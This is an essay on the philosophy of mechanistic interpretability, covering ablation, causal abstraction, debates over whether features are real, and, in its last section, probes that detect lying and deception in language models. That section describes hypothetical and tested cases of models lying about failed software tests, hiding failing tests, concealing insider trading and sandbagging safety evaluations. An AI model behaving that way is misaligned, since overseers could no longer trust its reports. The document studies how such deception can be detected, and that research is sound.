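Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when two causes are each sufficient for it, so neither is necessary. Suppose two attention heads each add 2 to a model's score for "are", and the model chooses "are" whenever the score is above 1. Removing one head leaves a score of 2, so the model still chooses "are", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that this head plays no part.

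In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that language models have backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when researchers ablate an earlier component. The ablated component was responsible for the output in the ordinary run, but the ablation hides this because the backup replaces it.

Jing and colleagues suggest that their ablations may have had weaker effects than their steering because other latents compensated. Setting the latents for similes to zero reduced similes in 48% of cases, while doing the same to random latents reduced them in 52%. This fits compensation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the model didn't use those latents for similes.

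The usual remedy is to remove the suspected duplicates together. In the example with two heads, removing both brings the score to 0, which shows their joint role. This works if researchers know which components to group. If they remove too much, any model will fail, as BERT did in some of the amnesic probing experiments. Joshi and colleagues also recommend testing a component in both directions, by disrupting it in a working run and restoring it in a disrupted one. Either head would pass the restoration test, since a score of 2 is enough to produce "are". Passing that test but failing the disruption test is a sign of redundancy, though it doesn't show where the other cause is.

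### Alignments that fit any network

An interchange along a direction assumes that the model stores the variable along a direction. To drop this assumption, researchers can transform the activation with a function φ, called an alignment map, swap one part of the result, and transform it back. If φ only rotates the activation, this is the ordinary interchange, but φ can also be a separate neural network.

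Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof's main further assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can lead to every output. Because each input has its own activation, φ can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. It can identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supply an activation that leads to that output.

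Both grammars for "dogs chase cats" would then match any network that handled the sentences. Interventions could not show which one the network used, so they would not help solve Quine's problem.

The experiments went further than the proof because they included networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to complete passages such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's only variable recorded the order of the names. With a neural network as the map, Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on Pythia models with random weights. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training.

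One remedy is to allow only rotations. In these experiments, the accuracy of such maps rose roughly with the model's own ability, so they were much less likely to give misleading results. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did without any intervention, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task. The restriction is also hard to justify independently. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in a non-linear form. This supports the restriction as a working assumption, but researchers will mostly find linear variables if they search mostly with linear maps.

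Testing the map on new material is a more convincing remedy. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Ordinary test sentences that reused the training names had not exposed the problem. Boguraev and colleagues ran a demanding check of the same kind by testing on a construction that was absent from training.

Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using linguistic rules to limit how researchers map a model's activations to the variables in a hypothesis. In Turkish, for example, the vowels of many suffixes must match the vowels of the word, so switching a feature for this rule on or off should change the suffix and little else. Such predictions would make a hypothesis easier to refute. But if the rules also determine which maps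 researchers may try, a linguist who starts from one of two equivalent grammars is likely to find that grammar in the model.

### Directions that join unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used a simple construction in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* to show that even a single direction can produce a false match. Suppose again that an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, though the model would output "are" if it were positive. The model chooses its verbs by another route that uses neither number.

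The direction halfway between them is v = (0.71, 0.71). The activation for "keys", (1, 0), has a component of 0.71 along v, and the activation for "key", (−1, 0), has a component of −0.71. An interchange along v from "keys" into "key" therefore adds 1.41 times v to the activation for "key", which gives (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model outputs "are". The difference in the first number has switched on the second number, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

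Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common among neurons. A layer usually has more neurons than numbers in its output, so many patterns of neuron activity cancel out and have no effect. In a task like the one about Juana and Kristi, distributed alignment search found a direction in one layer's neurons that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little. Makelov and colleagues also showed that editing a fact can work in the same way. This could explain why Peter Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them.

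Researchers can check a direction by splitting it into the part that later layers ignore and the part that they read, then swapping each separately. In the example, swapping either number alone has no effect, because later layers ignore the first and the second is 0 in both sentences. A direction that the model uses should keep its effect when the researcher leaves out the ignored part. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that did carry the positions of the names, in the activations that pass from layer to layer, and confirmed it with further experiments on how the model used it.

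Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had helped to develop distributed alignment search, published a reply in 2024. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reply as arguing that an intervention isn't necessarily faulty just because it uses directions that later layers ignore. This is a fair defence of a direction that lies partly among the ignored ones, provided the part that the model reads varies in ordinary use. In the example above that part never varies, so the defence doesn't apply.

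*Parasite Features* describes a related problem that doesn't need a dormant pathway. If a model correctly makes verbs agree in number, adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections doesn't change the model's behaviour. But a direction that combines this neuron with the model's real direction for number can make gender seem to control the verb. Swapping in the value along this combined direction from "The woman next to the counter" changes the output for "The man next to the counter" from "is" to "are".

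Real models contain directions that distinguish inputs without affecting the relevant output, so the extra neuron isn't needed. Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search found these parasite features in real models, for agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a match under interchange is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful. They also admit that it is hard to define when two directions in a network operate independently.

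The same worry applies to the results on fillers and gaps. A direction could combine a general signal for "this sentence has a filler" with a separate one that promotes a full stop. It would transfer to new constructions because they also have fillers. It would have little effect on the control with "ran" and "liked" because those sentences differ in their verbs, not in whether they have a filler. This would still mean that the model represents fillers similarly across constructions, but not that it uses this representation to expect a gap.

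Ablation can help expose the false match, because removing gender from an unaltered model's activations should leave its verbs unchanged. But removing a real cause would also have no effect if another part of the model compensated for the loss, so a negative result doesn't prove that a feature plays no causal role.

### Which claims each intervention supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims with a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung concerns associations, such as whether an activation predicts that a model will refuse a request. The middle rung concerns the effects of interventions, such as whether changing the activation makes refusals more common. The top rung concerns counterfactuals, such as whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt to which it gave a harmful answer. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support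 a claim on a higher one.

| Intervention | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The output depends on what the researcher removed, for the inputs tested | Whether that part carries the property in its label |
| Steering | The direction can control the output | Whether the model normally uses the direction |
| Interchange | The output follows the swapped value as the hypothesis predicts, for the pairs tested | Whether another hypothesis fits equally well, and whether ordinary runs use the same route |

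Joshi and colleagues are stricter about ablation. They treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, which an average over many prompts can't establish, and they think such claims are very hard to verify. This seems too pessimistic about part of the problem, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a component and compare the answers, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed, since a backup component may compensate for the change, and to establish that the change altered only the property in question.

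They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, comparing the wording of each claim with the method behind it. About half could be read as stronger than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper reported an effect from patching and then called the components "the" circuit for a behaviour, although other components might have produced the same effect. The figure is rough because it depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

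## Rival accounts of what makes a feature real

Two researchers can accept every result from probes, dictionaries and interventions and still disagree about whether a feature is real. One may call it real only if part of the network does what the label says, while the other may require only a summary that predicts what the model will write.

### Mechanistic realism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a trained network works in a particular way, and that explanations of it can be true or false. They use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of how a network gets from input to output in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts the network's activations at every layer, as well as its output.

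Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers. It might add the units, carry, and then add the tens, or it might look up each sum in a table. Both explanations predict the answer 62 for 27 + 35, but only the first predicts that some activation will represent the carry, and that this activation will be the same for 48 + 16, which also carries a 1.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be short and to use concepts that people can understand, as well as to predict activations. Prediction alone isn't enough, because a record of every multiplication the network performs would predict every activation perfectly without helping anyone understand the network.

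Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that the accurate new predictions of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from true. They argue that networks predict new data so well that their internal structure probably corresponds to something in the world. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, including under intervention, then the network probably works in roughly that way. As a possible example, they give Neel Nanda and colleagues' account of a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2. They admit that other explanations do worse, and that a model's performance changes when researchers substitute the explanation for the part it explains.

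Explanations in interpretability fairly often succeed without being true. Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm perfectly to networks with random weights, and Plascencia's sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations almost perfectly without recovering all the features he had put in them. Tests on new material expose some of these false successes. But even a well-tested explanation may have equally good rivals, a problem the *Dead Salmons* paper calls non-identifiability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that a network's ur-explanation is unique, but Putnam's argument doesn't establish this.

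For example, the six-entry and nine-entry dictionaries for coloured shapes are both faithful by this definition. A realist can reply that the six-entry dictionary is the right one because later layers respond to "blue" by itself. To test this, researchers would have to create an activation that no coloured shape produces, such as "blue" without any shape, and see how the later layers respond.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the best explanation depends on what people already know and what they want to do with it. Anyone who uses an SAE, for example, has already adopted a theory of what features are like. But an explanation that suits someone's knowledge and goals can still be wrong about the model.

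### Real patterns

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in some data is real if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing them item by item. This test doesn't involve mechanisms.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than recording every data point. Suppose a printer produces 900 dots in alternating black and white bars, but gets nine dots wrong. Recording every dot takes 900 bits. Identifying the position of one dot takes ten bits, so the same data can be described with a short rule for the bars plus about 90 bits to list the mistakes. The bars are a real pattern, even though the rule is wrong about 1% of the dots and doesn't describe how the printer works. If half the dots were wrong, the rule would save nothing. Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns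 in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that both could be real.

Dennett was mainly interested in beliefs and desires. He imagined aliens who could predict everything people do from the physics of their atoms. The aliens would foresee that a clump of atoms would move towards a coffee shop, but they wouldn't know that a person wanted coffee and believed the shop sold it. Their predictions would be perfect but extremely laborious, and Dennett thought the aliens would still be missing something real.

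Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, think the concept of a grammatical subject is real because an account of verb agreement in language models would be hopelessly complicated without it. Models make verbs agree with their subjects so reliably that they seem to follow a rule, but the processes behind this are probably messy and may correspond only roughly to "grammatical subject". One study of BERT, for instance, found that the model represents the subjects of passive verbs as less subject-like than those of active verbs with an object.

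Futrell and Mahowald don't think researchers should "declare victory" when they find such a pattern, since mechanisms are worth finding too. They imagine a neuron that is positive only when one word c-commands another. C-command is a relation between positions in a sentence's tree diagram, and linguists use it in many rules. Such a neuron would be good evidence that the relation is useful for processing English, and that a system can learn it with little built-in knowledge of language. Failing to find one would be harder to interpret. The method might be at fault, models might manage without a relation that people need, or people might not need it either. Futrell and Mahowald expect that no experiment will ever give such a clean result.

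In one of several replies by philosophers to Futrell and Mahowald's article, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman asked whether the patterns it describes are in the language or in the head. They also suggested that Futrell and Mahowald had the idea of real patterns partly backwards. In the Game of Life, a standard example of real patterns, a few simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off, producing complicated shapes that seem to crawl across it. Futrell and Mahowald instead describe a simple grammar on top of a complicated network.

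In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (April 2026), Futrell and Mahowald answered that belief is a better comparison than the Game of Life. Brains are complicated too, and people believe things they have never thought about, such as that the moon is not made of cheese. Probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to such a belief, but attributing it to people still helps predict what they will do.

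This answers the point about simplicity well, but it doesn't settle where the patterns are. If they are in the sentences, as Devitt thought grammar was, then "subject" could be real whatever happens inside a particular model. Interpretability researchers need the patterns to be in how a particular model is disposed to behave, so that one model could have a pattern that another lacks.

Raphaël Millière liked the idea of real patterns but thought Futrell and Mahowald had understated the value of interpretability, which might reveal the algorithm a model uses for a linguistic task. They replied that they share his enthusiasm but are more sceptical about how clean the answers will be, partly because an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there. They also noted that a brain would fail a test that required an exact circuit for each rule.

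A more serious difficulty is that Dennett's test is easy to pass. Both grammars for "dogs chase cats" compress the eight sentences equally well, so by this test both describe real patterns, and Quine's question about which one guides the speaker no longer arises. That may be the right result for a theory of language, but the grammars can differ on which words a model combines first, and someone who wants to repair the model may need to know the actual order.

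### Pragmatism

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition" of a network. Researchers worry that larger SAEs split one latent into several, but this is a problem only if one dictionary must be the right one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best decomposition for controlling a model's output could then differ from the best one for understanding how the model generalises.

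Those who think descriptions at different levels can be equally real draw their best argument from biology. A scientist studying a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, while another scientist explains the same event by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither description is more real than the other, and biologists don't argue about which is true.

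However, these two descriptions are compatible, because the channels explain the firing. Neither way of grouping "dogs chase cats" explains the other, and if they are claims about the order in which a model combines the words, at most one is true of any given run. The biological example supports accepting descriptions at several levels, but not rival descriptions at the same level.

Usefulness also depends on what people have tried so far. The latent in Pythia-70m that promoted plural verbs would have satisfied an engineer who only wanted more of them. It would have misled anyone who used it to predict the model's ordinary mistakes, because the model didn't use it to make verbs agree with their subjects. A pragmatist can say the latent was useful for the first purpose but not the second. But Williams and colleagues count causal understanding as a purpose too, and a researcher who seeks it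 wants much the same thing as a realist.

### What a representation has to do

These disputes are harder to follow because "feature" can mean something in the model or something in the world. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds that individual papers use the word in both senses. In an influential 2020 paper on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues described features as parts of a network connected by weights, but also described neurons that recognise "dog related features" such as heads. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the part that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. In the case of a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory they depict is the content.

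In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned philosophical ideas about representation into tests for language models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt her three conditions for an activation to represent a property:

- Information: a probe can read the property from the activation.
- Use: removing this information makes the model worse at tasks that depend on it.
- Misrepresentation: the activation can be wrong. If researchers insert the information into the activation for an input that lacks the property, the model should become more likely to treat the input as having it.

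According to Williams and colleagues, Harding argued that the deletion method behind amnesic probing can't distinguish the content researchers are targeting from other properties that accompany it.

The condition about error needs the most explanation. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the example of a frog with a brain state that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. To say that the frog mistook a bee for a fly, we have to say what the state is for. Evolution could determine this for the frog, and training could determine it for a language model by preserving states that help it predict the next token. Without some such account, Millière and Buckner argue, we can't use probes and interventions to distinguish a representation from a component that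 only passes on an effect.

Such an account lets researchers test whether a model has misrepresented something. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and a probe classifies the subject as plural. If shifting the activation towards the singular corrects the verb, the model had probably misrepresented the subject's number.

The latent that Solinsky and Pakhomov blamed for plural verbs after "The boys that the mother" is a similar case. If the latent's function is to give the number of the next verb's subject, it misfired at "mother". If its function is to keep track of "boys" until the main verb, it worked correctly, and later layers used it too early. Removing the latent helps the model either way, so the intervention can't show which function it has. It would help to know whether the latent usually stays active until the main verb, where the model does need the plural.

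### Tacit representation

All three of Harding's conditions require a vehicle to test. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that a model may have no such vehicle even for something that shapes its behaviour. He accepts a weak version of the feature hypothesis, that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts the strong version, that they represent everything this way and that each direction has a simple meaning people can understand in isolation. If the strong version were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely, and people could check the model for danger by reading through the catalogue.

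One of his arguments comes from Dennett. A chess player choosing a legal move might consult a mental picture of the board, but must then work out which moves are legal on the picture, which is much the same problem. To avoid an endless series of pictures, some part of the player has to respond correctly without consulting another representation. Dennett called this tacit representation. A player can always move knights correctly even if nothing in the player's head states the rule.

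Smith argues that a system can act for a reason that no part of it represents. His main example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations of a game. Suppose it prefers one move to another because a deep search leads, on average, to better positions. Researchers could find a number that records the preference, but they might examine the whole network without finding the reason for it, because the reason exists only in the search as a whole. Smith would be surprised to find a search like this in a language model's weights.

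He also points out that some variables have no meaning outside the computation. A program may count how many times it has repeated a step, but the count needn't correspond to anything in its input or output. If a language model had such a counter, people who label latents by reading the texts that activate them would probably get it wrong. Even a correct label may explain little. If we correctly label a latent "Arabic", we still don't know whether the model recognises the language by its alphabet or its grammar.

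The AlphaZero example is evidence of what is possible, but not of what is common in language models. In pythia-1b, a single direction carries almost all of one attention head's effect on agreement, so some important properties are represented by an identifiable internal state. It is less clear how much such directions leave out. The part of Claude's activations that Anthropic's dictionaries failed to reconstruct could contain undiscovered features or computation that doesn't divide into features at all. Smith's argument is therefore strongest against the idea of a complete catalogue of features. He agrees that looking for explicit representations may be a good way to find particular examples of worrying behaviour.

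### Features and the meanings of words

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, doubts that features are the basic units of meaning. He defends a form of holism, the view that a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they give similar numbers to words with similar meanings. Sparse auto-encoders suggest instead that a model builds the meaning of "king" from components such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

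Grindrod replies that the parts from which an activation can be rebuilt aren't necessarily parts of a meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable. The same strip could help rebuild several words, but nobody would call it a component of their meanings.

The latents don't look much like ingredients either. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, Grindrod found four clearly active latents in a small model. The one that contributed most responded to forms of "grow". The other three responded, respectively, to words ending in "-ing", words that often precede "me" or "myself", and apparently verbs used with parts of the body. A random sample from Gemma-2-2b included latents for salt, roofing materials and air conditioning systems, which are no more basic than words. Grindrod also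 looked at SAEs designed to make some latents more general, and still found no clear set of basic meanings. He concludes that latents belong in the same network of similarities as words.

He acknowledges that this raises a problem. There is always another direction between any two, so a model would contain infinitely many features, and they could hardly form a network of separate items. He answers that meanings are mostly discrete. Templeton and colleagues found latents for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall close together, but we wouldn't expect a meaningful feature between them. This intuition about meaning is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about the model.

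Grindrod treats two models as capturing a word's meaning in the same way if the word has the same neighbours in both. This works because the models share a vocabulary. But two SAEs may share fewer than half of their latents, even when trained on the same activations. Without a common list of latents, it is hard to say whether latents in the two SAEs have the same neighbours.

Even if Grindrod is right, his view does little to undermine realism about mechanisms. A latent for the plural could determine whether the model writes "is" or "are" even if it is not part of the meaning of "keys".

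### An imaginary feature

Suppose researchers train a probe to read formality from a model's activations while the model drafts letters. The probe's output predicts twenty of the model's choices, such as whether it writes "purchase" or "buy", uses contractions, or ends with "Yours faithfully". The researchers then find that a different group of heads and neurons controls each choice, and that removing the probe's direction from the activations changes none of the choices.

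A mechanistic realist would say that the model has twenty features and none for formality. The probe's direction also fails Harding's condition of use, and the model lacks the causal common factor that Davies required. But the realist still has to explain why the twenty choices occur together. Perhaps all twenty mechanisms respond separately to words such as "Dear Sir", which researchers could check by changing those words one at a time.

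Someone who accepts Dennett's criterion would call formality real despite the failed ablation, because one reading replaces twenty, as long as that reading plus a list of its exceptions is still shorter than the twenty. To test this, they would compare the lengths of the two descriptions on new letters. They could also change the addressee from a friend to a judge, which should shift most of the choices at once.

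A pragmatist would judge the probe by its use. It would help a company sort drafts by tone, but a company that wants to make its letters more formal would need another method, since steering along this direction would probably do nothing. Smith could say that the model represents formality tacitly. He would expect a catalogue of latents either to miss formality or to include the probe's direction and give the false impression that it controls the model's style. Grindrod would ask which words and latents lie near "formal", but his view implies nothing about what controls the style of the letters.

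All of them could agree on what the model will write in ordinary letters, but they would have reason to expect different things if the company retrained the model to use contractions. If one mechanism controlled all twenty choices, the model might also start writing "buy" and drop "Yours faithfully". If each choice had a separate mechanism, the other nineteen might well stay the same. The formality reading would then predict the letters less well, and the company could not have known this from the reading's earlier success. So people who want to rely on a feature in new conditions have a reason to look for its mechanism, even if they don't think a feature needs one to be real.

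Looking only at mechanisms also has a drawback. Researchers who had described all twenty circuits but had never thought of formality could explain each choice the model made in a letter to a judge. They might still be surprised that changing one word in the address altered nearly all of those choices.

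## What honesty and deception probes respond to

Whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, so researchers can't label lies just by reading the text, as they can with some confidence for the formality of a letter.

### Lies, deception and text about deception

Suppose again that a language model is reporting on a company's software tests, and that some of the tests failed. Here are four things it might write:

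- A false statement: the model misreads the log and reports that every test passed.
- A lie: it reports that every test passed, although it has worked out that some failed.
- Deception without a lie: it leaves the failing tests out of the final run and reports, truthfully, that every test in the final run passed.
- Text about deception: someone asks for a story, and it writes about an engineer who hides failed tests.

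Lying requires saying something one believes to be false, whereas deception requires an aim to mislead and can use true statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, illustrates the difference with an American court case. An examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied truthfully that his company had once had one in Zurich, leaving the examiner to conclude wrongly that he had never had one himself.

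It is unclear what would count as a belief in a language model. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, counts a model as having a belief if the model answers several related questions consistently. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer how strongly a model believes something from its outputs and use this to predict its responses to new prompts. The method works well for highly capable models. A belief of this kind is a real pattern in Dennett's sense. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), require a belief to be an internal representation that meets several criteria, and accept that models may not have any.

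Checking a model's answers for consistency doesn't always show whether it lied, either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a prompt can change what a model believes instead of making it lie, so a model that contradicts its earlier answer may be honest both times.

Intent is even harder to establish. Smith and his co-authors adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape alone, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may whine only because it has worked before. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes, and this is the kind of deception that most worries safety researchers. Watching how the dog behaves when its owner is clearly sceptical could help show whether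 it is more like the opossum or the poker player. If it keeps whining, it is probably following a habit.

A feature for intent would therefore have to track more than the words a model produces. Suppose the model writes "Every test in the final run passed" to a manager who doesn't know that some tests are missing, and then to the engineer who asked for their removal. The sentence is true both times, but it misleads only the manager. The feature should be high when the model writes to the manager and low when it writes to the engineer. It should also fall if the model learns that the manager has read the full log.

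### What the training examples contrast

Researchers who choose training examples for a probe are also choosing which of these concepts it can learn. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception. All of them were linear, and they differed mainly in their training data:

| Training examples | What differs between the two classes |
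|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities and Spanish words | Whether the statement is true |
| The same true facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | The instruction |
| Role-play in which a character has a reason to be honest or to deceive | Whether the character deceives someone |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | Whether the reply agrees with the prompt |
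| "Yes" and "no" as answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" | The answer |

Even with the simplest training set, in the first row, it is unclear whether a probe detects what is true or what the model believes, because the model's beliefs about these facts are mostly correct.

### Truth probes without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model knows without telling the probe which answers are true. They gave the model each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They subtracted the average activation for each kind of answer, so that the probe couldn't simply recognise the word "yes". The probe then gave each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", and training minimised this loss:

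loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should when exactly one answer is right. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on it rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to recover information about the right answer from inside the model even when the model's own answer was wrong.

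However, a probe can reach zero loss without tracking knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that it can do so by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its loss would be zero regardless of which answers were true.

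The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews to test whether it does. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and in many training runs the probe perfectly separated the prompts by the added word. When the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The method seems to find whatever yes-or-no property is most prominent in the activations.

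Probes trained with labels can have the same problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) criticised Burns's method and tested labelled probes modelled on earlier work by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. These probes classified scientific statements correctly 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer, but were right only 37% to 41% of the time on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe unaffected by the negation would have scored about 18%, so the negation must have had some effect. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%.

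In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced this kind of failure to a mixture of two directions, one for truth and one for whether a statement is negated. Separating the two made probes more reliable. In this case, better data and a better method fixed much of what had looked like a failure of the truth feature.

### A probe for the intention to deceive

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to detect deception itself in Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model. Their training prompts told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They supplied the model's reply themselves, using a true statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They trained a linear probe to identify from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last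 five tokens of each reply, where the truth of the statement usually becomes clear.

The probe can't succeed by detecting falsehoods, because the replies are the same in both halves of the training set. But the "deceptive" half contains no deception, since every sentence in it is true and the model didn't choose any of them.

The probe still did well on more realistic tests, in which the model played characters with a reason to lie, concealed insider trading, or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Goldowsky-Dill's group reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

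Other researchers have confirmed these figures. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that a rebuilt version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.963 on the role-playing test. With the threshold set so that only 1% of ordinary chat responses exceeded it, the probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive responses.

Goldowsky-Dill's group cautioned that the probe might partly be detecting text related to deception. In support of this, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) later found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a probe trained on the same instructions flagged many harmless passages of fiction.

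### Misleading truths

Berger tested whether truth probes respond to deception without false statements. He wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer, and a misleading answer that was not false. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey.

He first told three small models to deceive without lying. After two examples, Gemma-2-9b chose the misleading truth 74 times out of 97, Llama-3.1-8B 67 times and Mistral-7B 22 times. He then trained probes on true and false statements and applied them to false answers, misleading truths and honest answers. In Llama, the probe flagged 84%, 54% and 23% of these, respectively. In Gemma, it flagged 84%, 47% and 18%.

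The gap narrowed when Berger trained and tested the probes on short dialogues containing the statements. In Llama, the probe then flagged 74% of the misleading truths and only 7% of the honest answers. Berger suggests that such probes may pick up some sign of deceptiveness as well as falsity. A simpler explanation is that the probe responds to any unexpected answer, since the remark about African predators doesn't answer the question. Testing the probe on harmless answers that miss the point would help tell these explanations apart.

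The models also had no one to mislead. They chose from a list because a prompt told them to, and Berger accepts that this may have been a reflex or role-play. The probe results concern only what the activations contain when a model processes a true but misleading statement.

### Obedience, persona and style

von Klinski and colleagues looked for other properties that the earlier probes might be tracking. They asked models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would have believed it. On Llama-3.3-70B, most of the earlier probes separated the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the true and false answers came after different prompts, so a probe could succeed by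 recognising the prompt.

When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-trained probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of his group's role-play-trained probe fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819.

Another test compared true answers that disobeyed an instruction with false answers that followed it. A prompt might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the researchers supplied either "(13)", which is right but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but in the right brackets. Almost every earlier probe did worse than chance, and the instruction-trained one scored 0.170, so it usually rated the correct answer as more deceptive. This may be because, in the "deceptive" half of its training data, the model is told to deceive but then states a truth, so the label coincides with disobedience.

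This could also explain an example from Natarajan and colleagues. A prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even if that meant leaving things out. The model answered a question about software faults truthfully, but the probe trained on the standard instructions flagged the answer as deceptive.

von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts and added cases in which the prompt demands a wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the test of obedience, as one would expect, because these cases break the link between truth and obedience. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, since its training included no characters. It is still a detector of falsehoods, however, and its training gives it no reason to flag a true statement that misleads.

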